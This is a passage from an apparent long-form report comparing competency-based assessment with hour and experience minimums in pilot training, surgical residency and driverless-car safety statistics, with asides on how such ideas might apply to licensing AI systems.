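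Under the old system, an examiner might have asked the captain to repeat the approach. In competency-based training, the instructor looks for the cause of the problem. The captain flew accurately after the approach, and the crew chose the right checklist, but the captain delegated almost nothing and never asked the controller for a delay. The instructor grades manual flying at 3 and workload management at 1, citing the descent to 400 feet as the behaviour that endangered the flight.

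In the manoeuvres phase the captain abandons several more landings without difficulty, which supports the diagnosis. The instructor then sets a different problem, a fuel leak at night while fog is closing the destination. The captain again tries to do everything alone, so the instructor stops the simulator and asks who was flying the aircraft. On the next attempt the captain hands over the controls, asks for time in a holding pattern and works out a plan with the first officer. If the captain keeps this up in later flights, the final grade may be 3 and the captain goes back to work; otherwise the captain stays off passenger flights.

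Another instructor could have diagnosed the first approach differently. The captain may have been slow because the flight computer had new software, which would suggest a weakness in knowledge or in using the automation. Or the worst failing may have been breaking the 1,000-foot rule, which is a matter of procedures. Instructors can see the speed and hear what the pilots say, but they have to infer the competency, and each diagnosis leads to different training.

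### Do competencies carry over?

The case for evidence-based training depends heavily on skills transferring from one situation to another. ICAO expects a pilot who has mastered a limited set of competencies to be able to manage situations that nobody foresaw. If that is right, good workload management during a hydraulic failure is evidence that the pilot would also cope with a fuel leak, a fire or an emergency no instructor has thought of.

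Some old evidence suggests that pilots' competencies do not always transfer from one situation to another. In the early 1990s, an airline industry committee developing simulator tests was surprised to find that crews who managed their workload well in one scenario managed it badly in another. Douglas Farrow, a former manager of the Federal Aviation Administration's training programme for airlines, and KD VanDrie, who managed it at US Airways, describe this finding in Halldale's *Clearing the Confusion About AQP, CBTA, & EBT*. They conclude that transfer is more likely for the three technical competencies than for the others, which seem to depend more on the situation.

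They give no figures, and poor grading could have produced the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to put the same crews through several scenarios and have several instructors grade each one. If the instructors agreed with each other and the crews still did well in one scenario and badly in the next, the competency would be a weak guide to behaviour in a new emergency. Until someone shows that it is a better guide, an examiner should see a competency in several different situations before relying on it. The three-year cycle helps because pilots meet new scenarios in each module.

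An examiner could measure transfer directly in an AI system by running it through many scenarios and checking how well performance in one predicts performance in another, which no airline can afford to do with a pilot.

### The Advanced Qualification Program

The United States had moved away from fixed lists about two decades before ICAO published its manual. About 90% of its airline pilots now train under the Advanced Qualification Program, which Farrow and VanDrie managed. They trace its method to the Second World War, when the psychologist Robert Gagné and others advised the armed forces to analyse each job and teach recruits only what the job required.

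An airline in the programme lists the tasks of flying a particular aircraft and breaks them into hundreds of items of knowledge, skill and attitude. If four tasks require the same items, the airline may need to teach only one. The programme's governing rule makes no manoeuvres compulsory, so airlines can drop or shorten training when their data justify it. Farrow and VanDrie write in Halldale that the sessions are no longer than they were three decades ago, although critics had expected the task lists to keep growing.

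The programme also includes "first look" manoeuvres, which pilots fly without briefing or practice. These show how well pilots have retained a skill since the previous cycle, whereas a test at the end of a training session partly measures what they learned in that session. The main evaluation comes at the end and is a realistic flight much like the one that opens an evidence-based module. Each cycle produces more than 50 grades per pilot. Airlines send these grades to the FAA every month without the pilots' names, so the regulator can see which skills are weak across a whole fleet.

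Farrow and VanDrie criticise evidence-based training because it appears to test pilots before the training but not after it. This is a little unfair, since ICAO wants instructors to assess pilots throughout the module and to keep anyone who is below standard at the end off passenger flights. But by then the instructor has been interrupting and coaching, so the final grades are a weaker guide to how the pilots would do on their own. An airline could avoid this problem by ending with a second flight in which the instructor gives no help. ICAO lets authorities accept a different order of phases, mainly so that airlines already in the American programme can keep their existing order.

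The drawback of the American system is the expertise it requires. Human-factors scientists and specialists in course design ran the programme at the FAA, and each airline has to maintain six sets of documents. ICAO's basic version comes ready-made for each generation of aircraft, which suits airlines without such specialists.

### Whether instructors agree

A grade is useful to a regulator only if another instructor would have given a similar one. Before an airline starts evidence-based training, ICAO requires it to check that its instructors grade consistently. Instructors must pass an assessment, take a refresher course every year and be reassessed every three years. However, ICAO sets no minimum level of agreement, and its manual gives no figures on how closely instructors agree in practice.

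A simple percentage of matching grades can mislead. Imagine that two instructors watch recordings of the same 100 pilots and each fails ten. They agree on 86 of the pilots, which sounds respectable. But two instructors who failed ten pilots each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

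κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, both instructors failed the same three pilots, and each failed seven others whom the other instructor passed. Whether those fourteen pilots kept flying would depend on which instructor assessed them.

Instructors who agree with each other can also be wrong, because they can share a bias. If instructors at Todd and Thomas's Airline B all capped junior pilots' marks, they would have agreed very closely. An airline could catch such errors by asking instructors to grade recordings that don't reveal the pilots' seniority.

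The industry has been slow to collect data on grader agreement outside evidence-based training. Yann Renier, IATA's head of training and licensing, says in Halldale's *Competency-Based Training Faces New Demands As Its Scope Expands* that checks on this agreement are compulsory for evidence-based training but "not yet effectively implemented" for other competency-based courses. This gap is serious where the grades lead to a licence, because those trainees have no record of safe airline flying to consider alongside their grades.

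### Effects on accidents

Neither ICAO's manual nor Farrow and VanDrie's article offers a study showing that either programme has reduced accidents. ICAO's data show what pilots need to learn, but not whether the new sessions teach it. Farrow and VanDrie point out that no airline in the American programme had had a death attributed to pilot error for more than 15 years. But the pilots' union credits the 1,500-hour rule for much the same record, and nine in ten airline pilots are in the programme, which leaves few others to compare them with. Farrow and VanDrie also accept that the traditional courses still produce "reasonably well-prepared pilots".

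A direct study would be extremely hard. Suppose one flight in five million ends in a fatal accident, which is close to the recent world average, and better training would halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 230 million flights with each kind of training. The two groups together would equal more than ten years of the world's airline traffic.

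Researchers could instead study more common events, such as crews continuing an unstable approach when they should abandon it. Flight recorders show how often this happens, so an airline that changed its training could compare the rates before and after within months. ICAO recommends tracking such trends. An improvement would be evidence that the training had changed what pilots do on ordinary flights, though researchers could still only estimate how many accidents it prevented.

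### The multi-crew pilot licence

ICAO's manual on evidence-based training covers recurrent training for airline pilots who already hold licences. Hour minimums for initial licences largely remain, so the manual does not prove that aviation has replaced hours with competencies, as people sometimes claim. Halldale describes the wider movement as teaching skills "in preference to completing a set number of training hours", which is a fair account of its aim. But a regulator who used the manual as a precedent for abolishing exposure rules would be relying on a programme whose pilots had all already met such a rule.

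The multi-crew pilot licence, which ICAO introduced and Europe adopted in 2006, is the closest to a competency-based initial licence. It prepares beginners specifically to work as airliner co-pilots. Instructors assess trainees against stated competencies from early on, and much of the training takes place in simulators with two pilots working together.

Even this licence has an exposure rule, since the international standard requires at least 240 hours of training in real and simulated flight combined. That is more than a commercial licence requires, but a school can move many more of the hours from small aircraft to a simulator of the kind of aircraft the cadet will fly.

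The licence also limits its holder to working as a co-pilot beside a captain. To become a captain, the pilot needs the airline transport licence, which requires 1,500 hours of flying. Pilots can therefore start work under supervision once their competency has been assessed, but they need accumulated exposure before they can take command. Hospitals similarly entrust junior doctors with some tasks before letting them work alone.

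The results are harder to judge than the design. The cadets in Todd and Thomas's study joined with roughly the experience of a new multi-crew pilot, and all met the standard in the simulator. That is encouraging for low-hour entry in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of this licence. Airlines also tend to select multi-crew cadets before training begins, so even a direct comparison would have to separate the quality of the course from that of the recruits.

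### Rules up to 2030

Countries have adopted the new methods unevenly. The United Arab Emirates was among those that accepted evidence-based training as an alternative to traditional checks after 2013, and Australia introduced competency standards for all flight crew qualifications in 2014. The European Union adopted its rules for the basic version of evidence-based training in December 2020. According to IATA, Europe's aviation regulator was also working on competency-based rules for pilot licensing and expected results in 2022. A later EU regulation applies the approach to air traffic controllers and describes it as ICAO's "preferred route to all aviation personnel licensing". ICAO's 2013 manual is now out of date. Intertek Inform, a standards seller, lists a replacement from April 2026 on its catalogue page, *Manual of Evidence-Based Training*.

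Further ICAO requirements are due in 2028. Renier expects them to require course designers to prove that they can design a competency-based programme, and training schools to collect and analyse more data on whether their instructors' assessments agree. ICAO's work programme for that year also includes new provisions on manual flying, automation and monitoring. None of these changes would abolish minimum flight hours.

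ICAO plans a bigger change in 2030, when it will seek to advance competency-based training as a route to every pilot licence. Its licensing panel has been drafting rules for what it calls "advanced" competency-based training. Straume explains that these would let a country license someone who had not met some or all of the time-based requirements. The proposals were still under discussion in 2026, when *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026), written for the controllers' federation IFATCA, noted that they were "of particular concern to pilots".

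Under the draft, only approved training organisations could offer these courses, and the panel was considering extra safeguards against schools that misuse them. Such safeguards are justified because a school can exaggerate a student's competence more easily than it can invent several hundred hours of flying, and it may lose business if it fails too many students. If a country waives the hours requirement, it will need independent examiners, or at least regular evidence that outsiders would give the school's students the same grades.

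## Medical residency: years, case counts and entrustment

Doctors learn a specialty during residency, several years of supervised hospital work after medical school. A residency usually lasts a fixed time and includes set periods in particular departments. Since 2001, reformers in the United States have tried to make progress depend on demonstrated ability instead, an approach called competency-based medical education. Medicine also has studies that compare assessments of doctors with what later happened to their patients, while aviation mostly lacks comparable studies.

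### Five years and 850 operations

American general surgery has an unusually detailed exposure rule for board certification. Many hospitals expect surgeons to be certified, although certification is not legally a licence. To apply, a surgeon needs at least five years of residency, with 48 weeks of full-time clinical work in each. The American Board of Surgery's *Certification Process* also requires 54 months of clinical surgery with growing responsibility and 850 operations as surgeon, including at least 200 during the year as chief resident, the most senior trainee.

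Residents report their operations by category, so the count is more informative than a pilot's total hours, but like any count, it doesn't show how well the operations went. Under the same rules, supervisors must formally assess only six operations, or about one in every 140, and six other pieces of clinical work.

Phung, Daniels and colleagues write in *Multispecialty Trainee Perspective* that fixed-time training assumes particular clinical experiences will give residents the abilities they need. When they wrote in 2023, nearly all American programmes still had a fixed length. The American Board of Surgery has become more sceptical of the evidence it traditionally used, and now describes case logs, programme directors' attestations and test results as "surrogate measures of competence".

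### Milestones and entrustable activities

The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits American residencies, began the reform in 2001 by setting out six general competencies: patient care, medical knowledge, professionalism, communication, learning from one's own practice, and working within the health system. In 2013 it added the Milestones, which describe what a resident can do at each stage of developing a competency. Programmes rate every resident on them twice a year. In family medicine, for example, new residents are expected to be at level 1, level 4 is the target for graduation, and level 5 is an aspiration.

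A surgeon can't tell from a Milestone rating of 3.5 for working within the health system whether to leave the resident alone with a patient. In 2005 the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed assessing trainees on **entrustable professional activities**, which are closer to that decision. Each is a piece of real work, such as managing a patient with a hernia, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee is ready. **Entrustment** is the supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a given task with a stated, lower level of supervision.

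One activity draws on several competencies. For the operating phase of a hernia repair, the American Board of Surgery's *CCC Guide* matches the rating "practice ready" to level 4 on four Milestones, covering patient care, knowledge and learning from practice. A committee can therefore use low entrustment ratings to look for the competencies that are weak, as an instructor does after a pilot's bad approach.

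On the board's rating form, supervisors record how much supervision they would want if the trainee faced the same problem again. Each rating is therefore a small prediction about future work, as a licence is. It also draws on a judgement that surgeons already make in every operation, when they decide whether to take over.

### Learning to remove a gallbladder

Under the American Board of Surgery's *Evaluation & Management of a Patient with Gallbladder Disease*, a trainee who earns trust in this activity can manage inflamed gallbladders, gallstones and pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The activity excludes cancer and bile duct injuries. Supervisors give separate ratings for care before, during and after the operation.

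Suppose a new resident helps remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery. The resident knows the anatomy but has only basic skills, so the supervising surgeon operates and explains while the resident holds the camera, a role the board calls "limited participation".

A year later the resident can use the instruments but may not know exactly where to cut. The surgeon supervises directly, standing at the table and actively helping throughout. The help matters most when the resident clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct, because the main bile duct runs close by and a surgeon can mistake one for the other.

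With more practice, the resident can do straightforward cases under indirect supervision. The surgeon no longer directs each step but is available if the anatomy is unusual. When the gallbladder is badly inflamed, the surgeon may come back to the table, since a resident trusted with routine cases may not be ready for a difficult one. Eventually the supervisors rate the resident practice ready, meaning they would trust the resident to handle cases within the scope without supervision. The resident may have reached that level in aftercare a year earlier.

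In a fixed-time programme, however, a resident rated practice ready in the third year still has two years to serve. The rating can change how closely the surgeon supervises, but not when the resident graduates.

### The committee and its evidence

A clinical competency committee reviews all of a resident's evaluations at least every six months, judges progress on the Milestones and advises the programme director, so no single supervisor decides that the resident is ready for independent practice. In *Reimagining the Clinical Competency Committee to Enhance Education*, Goldhamer, Martinez-Lage and colleagues (2022) want these committees to draw on direct observation in varied settings, and on the views of patients and other staff as well as doctors.

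Many committees do less than this. Goldhamer and colleagues cite a study of 34 Californian programmes in which most committees focused on struggling residents. Some committees give every resident the same score on all the Milestones. Others treat the absence of complaints as evidence of readiness, which is close to relying on time served. No one has settled how many observations are enough.

*Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* reports about 55,000 entrustment ratings from the first year of their use in American surgery. (An EPA is an entrustable professional activity.) Average ratings rose with each year of training, as they should. But residents received an average of only 11.5 ratings, less than one for each activity on the board's list. Supervisors submitted 10,770 ratings for gallbladder disease and 131 for severe pancreatitis, so a committee would have had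 a fair amount of evidence about the first but almost none about the second, which is less common and dangerous.

Trainees' ratings also depend on who rates them. *Model-Based Operative Performance Expectations for Quantifying Competency in General Surgery* (Krumm, Marcotte and George, 2023) analysed 63,248 ratings of 2,605 trainees from a separate phone-based system. Past success at a procedure predicted later success. After adjusting for the year of training and the type and complexity of the case, whether a trainee was rated practice ready varied more with the rater than with the trainee. With the rater held constant, the paper's statistical model distinguished practice-ready performances from others fairly well. Given one of each, it assigned the practice-ready performance the higher probability 81% of the time.

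A committee can reduce this problem by collecting ratings from many supervisors, so that harsh and lenient ones partly cancel out, but this takes time. *Implementing the 5 Core Components of Competency-Based Medical Education* (2025) describes eight emergency medicine programmes that aimed for one rating per resident per shift, across 22 activities. Coordinators spent an estimated two to 15 hours a month on the scheme, and participation among senior doctors ranged from 22% to 100%.

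From 2028, the American Board of Surgery will require applicants for its qualifying exam to submit a profile of ratings across all the activities. It is also keeping its minimums for years of training and number of operations.

### Trials of variable time

In July 2009 the University of Toronto's orthopaedic surgery programme began one of the longest trials of competency-based training. It divided the training into 21 modules of increasing difficulty, and residents advanced when they met a module's objectives. They practised intensively in simulation from the start, and supervisors assessed them often. *Eight-year outcomes of a competency-based residency training program in orthopedic surgery* (Nousiainen, Mironova and colleagues, 2018) reports that some residents finished early, although the pilot had not aimed to shorten training. *What Educators Are Reading*, the American Thoracic Society's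 review of the study, adds that many residents took four years instead of five, and that all the graduates passed the national exams and completed further specialist training.

The Toronto programme is good evidence that some surgeons can meet the usual standard in less time. It is weaker evidence for removing time requirements in general, because Toronto also changed the teaching, and residents may learn faster with more simulation and feedback. The programme also needed more money, teaching time and administrative support. Exam passes don't measure how well the graduates' patients did compared with other surgeons' patients.

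Canada's national scheme, Competence by Design, is more cautious. Residents move through stages as supervisors document their work and a committee reviews it. Memorial University's *Orthopedic Surgery Residency Program* calls this a hybrid of time-based and outcomes-based training. The scheme has brought a heavy load of assessment. Phung and colleagues cite a study of Canadian programmes that identified nine burdens on residents.

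Dutch law dropped strict durations for residency in 2014, and programmes used entrustable activities to make the length flexible (ten Cate, 2025, *Time variability in medical training*). Training became about three months shorter on average. Residents can start at any time of year, so a hospital can replace someone who finishes early. Programme directors can decide whether a part-time trainee needs to make up the missed time.

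Three months is a small reduction, especially since Dutch doctors now spend an average of more than three years between medical school and residency, mostly in clinical or research jobs. They therefore start residency with more exposure than the formal length of training suggests. The Dutch case shows that flexible training can work administratively, but it is weak evidence of how doctors with much less experience would do.

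In the main American trial, Promotion in Place, a resident who meets explicit criteria can graduate early and work as an attending (a fully qualified hospital doctor) in the same institution until the normal graduation date. The designers call this period "sheltered independence", because familiar colleagues are still nearby. Residents who are not ready stay longer and get extra teaching.

Getting permission was difficult. Of 46 residency programmes in a Massachusetts hospital group, ten expressed interest, but seven of those withdrew, partly because of the pandemic and changes of director. The other three asked their specialty boards for exemptions, but only the pathology programme at Massachusetts General Hospital received the one it needed, according to *Promotion in Place* (2024). It began its pilot in 2020, and an obstetrics programme in Michigan followed.

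General surgery programmes across the country can now apply to join the pilot. Smith's article for the American Medical Association, *"Promotion in Place" could be the biggest change to GME in years*, reports that the organisers expect at least 30 programmes to be able to graduate residents early by January 2028. ("GME", graduate medical education, covers residency.) Early graduates must meet every usual requirement except time in training. The pilot therefore tests whether surgeons need five years of training, but still requires 850 operations.

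*Milestone Attainment of Accelerated 3-Year MD Graduates Compared to Nonaccelerated Graduates* (Macerollo, Santen and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 graduates of three-year American medical schools with 1,638 other first-year residents in the same family medicine programmes. The three-year graduates' Milestone ratings were equal or up to about 0.1 points higher on the five-point scale. However, many of them had trained in the hospitals where they were later rated, so supervisors may have favoured people they knew, and students who choose a shorter course are probably unusual in other ways.

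### Whether to slow down

Ten Cate summarises two commentaries, published within weeks of each other, that reached opposite conclusions about time-variable training. Rose and Long (2024) support competency-based training but want to "tap the brakes on time variability", including Promotion in Place. They fear that hospitals will press residents who qualify early into doing attendings' work on residents' pay, and they predict chaos and unintended consequences. Khachadoorian-Elia (2025) answers that "the time is now". Drawing on studies from other countries, she argues that medical educators should stop putting off the work of overcoming the difficulties.

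At a meeting that Phung and colleagues describe, trainees asked who would cover the shifts of residents who left early and who would pay for those who needed longer. The surgery pilot partly addresses the objection about exploitation, because early graduates become attendings who can bill for their work, though they aren't guaranteed an attending's salary. Hospitals could settle pay and staffing before anyone graduates early.

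A harder problem is whether the assessments are good enough. John Andrews, who oversees residency innovation at the American Medical Association, told Smith that the project "hinges on our ability to trust our assessments". A fixed term gives a weak resident more time to improve even if the committee has misjudged them. A resident who graduates early because of a lenient rating loses that time. Sheltered independence partly makes up for this, provided colleagues watch the new attending's results.

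ten Cate points out that neither commentary discusses extending training, which may matter more for patients. He reproduces a graph by Epstein and colleagues of obstetricians' complication rates in New York and Florida. The quarter of new graduates with the worst rates improved considerably over the following years, and ten Cate suggests that they might have done some of that learning under supervision. Some of the improvement may be an illusion, since doctors who were partly unlucky in their first year would tend to look better later even if they learned nothing. But if even half of it is real, the fixed term is too short for some residents, and their patients bear the cost.

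### What shorter hours show

Limits on working hours offer another way to study reduced exposure. In 2003 the ACGME limited American residents to 80 hours a week and restricted their shifts. With 48 working weeks a year, a five-year residency contains 19,200 hours at that limit and 11,520 at the European Union's limit of 48 hours a week, but a rule that counts years treats the two as equal.

The two best-known trials of American residents' working hours are FIRST, in 119 surgery programmes, and iCOMPARE, in 63 internal medicine programmes. Each randomly assigned programmes to the standard shift rules or to more flexible ones that allowed longer shifts and less rest between them. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, reviews the results. Patients in the flexible programmes did no worse by the trials' criteria, and the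 ACGME relaxed its shift rules in 2017.

These trials don't test total exposure, although they sometimes come up in arguments about it. Both groups kept the 80-hour limit, so residents in either could finish with about the same number of hours. The trials also measured outcomes for patients treated by residents who were still supervised. A lack of experience would be more likely to show later, once the doctors were working alone.

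*Association of residency work hour reform with long term quality and costs of care of US physicians* (Jena, Farid and colleagues, 2019) examined whether limits on residents' work hours affected the care they later gave in independent practice. It used 485,685 hospital admissions of Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, to compare internists in their first year of independent practice before and after the limits had covered a full residency. Internists in their tenth year, who had all trained before the limits, served as a control for general improvements in care.

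| Deaths within 30 days of admission | 2000–2006 | 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients of first-year internists | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| Patients of tenth-year internists | 11.2% | 10.6% |

Mortality fell in both groups, and after adjustment the researchers found no significant difference attributable to the reform. Jena, Schoemaker and Bhattacharya (2014) had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of Florida hospitals, *Exposing Physicians to Reduced Residency Work Hours Did Not Adversely Affect Patient Outcomes After Residency*.

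Residents can evidently lose some hours of training without noticeable harm to their later patients. The lost hours were probably among the least useful, since many came at the end of very long weeks. Nobody knows exactly how many hours each doctor lost, and the larger study covers only internists. There is more reason to worry about surgeons. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* cites an earlier review which found that shorter shifts had reduced junior residents' surgical experience and moved work to their seniors. An 80-hour week still leaves a great deal of practice, so none of these results would justify cutting a five-year residency to two years.

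### Exam scores and Milestone ratings

Doctors' scores on written exams predict how their patients fare. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 admissions. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all patients died within that time, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 admissions. By 30 days, the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%.

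Licensing exams for American doctors show a similar pattern. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covers 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with any of five common serious conditions. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Differences between hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in mortality and differences between doctors for 5%, so no test of individual doctors could explain most of it. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, produced the study, though an earlier analysis of the same data found nearly the same effect.

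All these doctors had passed, so the studies only compare qualified people with higher and lower scores. They also don't show that the tested knowledge itself saved patients. High scorers may be more diligent or reason better at the bedside, and a language model with the same score might have neither advantage.

The evidence on Milestones conflicts. Gray and colleagues found no significant association between doctors' ratings at the end of residency and any of the patient outcomes they examined. Compared with low overall ratings, high ratings could have been associated with anything from a 5% reduction to an 11% increase in seven-day deaths.

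*Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* (Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2024) reported a more positive result for surgery. The study followed 327 new vascular surgeons who repaired 4,213 aneurysms, which are dangerous swellings of the main artery. In programmes with an average rating of 3.5, each extra point on a surgeon's own rating was associated with half the odds of a major complication. In programmes with an average of 4, there was no clear association, perhaps because generous programmes give nearly everyone high marks, so the ratings do little to distinguish between surgeons. But this difference between programmes was only just statistically significant and needs confirming.

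Results in general surgery also conflict. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kendrick and colleagues that found no association between Milestones ratings and complications or deaths. Wirtalla and colleagues used machine learning on more of the ratings and found some Milestones that predicted both. Searching many patterns makes chance findings more likely, so these results should be checked on new surgeons.

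Milestone ratings predict patients' experience more consistently. In Chen and colleagues' study of 1,349 doctors, 83.2% of patients gave the top overall rating to doctors with higher communication scores, compared with 79.7% for doctors with lower scores. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors rated below the target for communication and professionalism were more likely to receive complaints in their first year of practice. Supervisors see residents talk to patients every day, so they probably have better evidence about residents' communication than about whether their decisions will prevent deaths.

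### Volume and skill

The standard evidence that surgical experience matters is Birkmeyer, Stukel and colleagues' *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (2003). They examined 474,108 Medicare patients who had one of eight heart, blood vessel or cancer operations. For all eight, patients of surgeons who did the operation more often were less likely to die. Compared with patients of high-volume surgeons, patients of low-volume surgeons had odds of death that ranged from 1.24 times as high for lung removal to 3.61 times as high for removal of part of the pancreas.

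These studies measure how often a surgeon currently does the operation, which is more like a pilot's recent hours in one type of aircraft than total flying hours. They can't show by themselves that practice makes surgeons safer, because good surgeons also attract more patients.

Another way to judge surgeons is to watch them operate. In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan to each submit one video of a keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients. Surgeons rated in the bottom quarter had a complication rate of 14.5% and a death rate of 0.26%, compared with 5.2% and 0.05% for those in the top quarter.

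That is a large difference to detect from one video per surgeon, chosen by the surgeon. Using ten or more raters, who could not favour a senior colleague, probably helped a great deal. A journal letter, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that the result might not hold for other operations. Two follow-up studies in Michigan tested this on sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation that removes part of the stomach. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) used the ratings of bypass videos to predict sleeve results. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) used ratings of videos of the sleeve operation itself, from 25 surgeons.

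| Operation on the video | Operation the patients had | Complications, top / bottom quarter | Repeat operations, top / bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Bypass | 5.2% / 14.5% | 1.6% / 3.4% |
| Bypass | Sleeve | 5.7% / 5.5% | No significant correlation |
| Sleeve | Sleeve | No significant correlation | 0.24% / 0.92% |

The 2016 study concludes that an assessment of one procedure may not apply to a related one. But in the later result, even skill at the sleeve operation did not predict its overall complication rate, though it did predict repeat operations and bleeding. Perhaps the sleeve is easy enough that most competent surgeons get similar results, in which case bypass skill might transfer and still make little difference. Skill ratings do seem to predict outcomes for some other demanding operations. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic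 procedures* includes a study of 171 bowel operations in which complications followed 8.7% of the operations with passing video scores and 25% of those with failing scores.

In the 2016 study, surgeons in the top quarter for skill did 240 weight-loss operations a year, compared with 105 in the bottom quarter, so the complication gap in the bypass study may partly reflect practice. A hospital can use both volume and skill to predict which surgeons will do well without knowing which causes which. But if it sets a minimum volume to make surgeons better, the cause matters, because the extra operations might not improve a poor surgeon's skill.

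A surgeon's volume and skill also vary from task to task. Abbott, Krumm and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Trainee Performance and Alignment with Surgical Program Director Expectations*, analysed ratings of 29,885 operations by American surgical residents. A graduating resident's estimated chance of being ready for practice ranged from 59% to 99%, depending on the procedure. Readiness was only weakly related to how important programme directors considered the procedure, and residents had few chances to learn many of the important ones.

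Supervisors can entrust residents with one activity at a time, but certification at the end of residency covers all of general surgery, including operations that perhaps four in ten graduates are not ready to perform. Hospitals can restrict what a new surgeon does, and a sensible surgeon will ask for help. An authority could write the same task-by-task limits into an AI system's licence and set a level of supervision for each task.

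## What a driving record can prove statistically

A fleet of driverless cars running the same software can cover millions of miles in a week, so driving looks like the best case for licensing an AI system on its track record. How much the record proves depends on how common the failure is. Road injuries are frequent enough to measure well, but deaths are so rare that their rate can remain uncertain after hundreds of millions of miles.

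### The 3/n rule

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance λ of a fatal failure in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The chance that it covers n miles without a death is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

The unit can be hours or patients as well as miles. The same formula gave the bound on candidate A's failure rate at the waterworks.

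Rearranging the formula gives the mileage needed for a given target, n ≈ 3/λ. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its target. Meeting it requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

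A single death considerably raises the mileage required. The bound becomes about 4.7/n after one death and 6.3/n after two, so the fleet would need roughly 435 million miles with one death and 580 million with two.

The 95% means that a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. The probability that this fleet is safer than the average driver isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safer before it drove a mile.

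### Measuring the rate and proving an improvement

A clean record of 275 million miles would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. An authority might also want to know the fleet's actual death rate. The random error in a count of x deaths is about √x, so the relative error is about 1/√x. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence therefore requires (1.96/0.20)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

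Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers is about as hard. Over 5 billion miles, average drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. That gap is just large enough to be statistically significant, but half the time the fleet will be unlucky, have more than 43 deaths and fail the test. To give it an 80% chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock use

n = 0.8H × ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.2H)²

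where H is the human death rate, 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 sets the chance of passing at 80%. The result is about 11 billion miles. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so the mileage climbs steeply as the difference shrinks. For a 5% improvement it is 215 billion miles.

Large improvements are much easier to prove. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than average drivers would have about an 87% chance of having no more than two deaths in 580 million miles, which is few enough to pass.

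| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

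### When the formula misleads

These figures assume a constant failure rate, but developers usually update their software while they collect the miles. Pooling miles across versions makes the current version look worse than it is if the updates removed faults, and better than it is if the latest update added one. Waymo, the robotaxi company, pools most of its driverless miles across versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few miles per version for reliable statistics, and that most of the miles are recent.

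Miles are also not fully independent. A power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights can expose the same fault in hundreds of cars within an hour. If a fleet has never driven through a power cut, its record provides no evidence about that fault, however large the fleet is. When failures cluster like this, the formula understates the uncertainty.

A driving record must also come from the conditions the licence will cover. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five areas with little snow, so it is not evidence about snowy roads, or about freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

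A developer can also defeat the rule by choosing when to start counting. Suppose a company releases a new version after every death and resets the count to zero. Even if every version is as dangerous as the average driver, each has a 5% chance of reaching 275 million miles without a death. On average, the company would reach that mark after 19 deaths. An authority therefore needs the whole history, including the versions the company has retired.

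### Using injuries to predict deaths

Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in 2013, so a fleet needs about a seventieth of the mileage to show the same thing about its injury rate as about its death rate. Airbag deployments are also fairly common, and counting them depends less on whether someone reports an injury.

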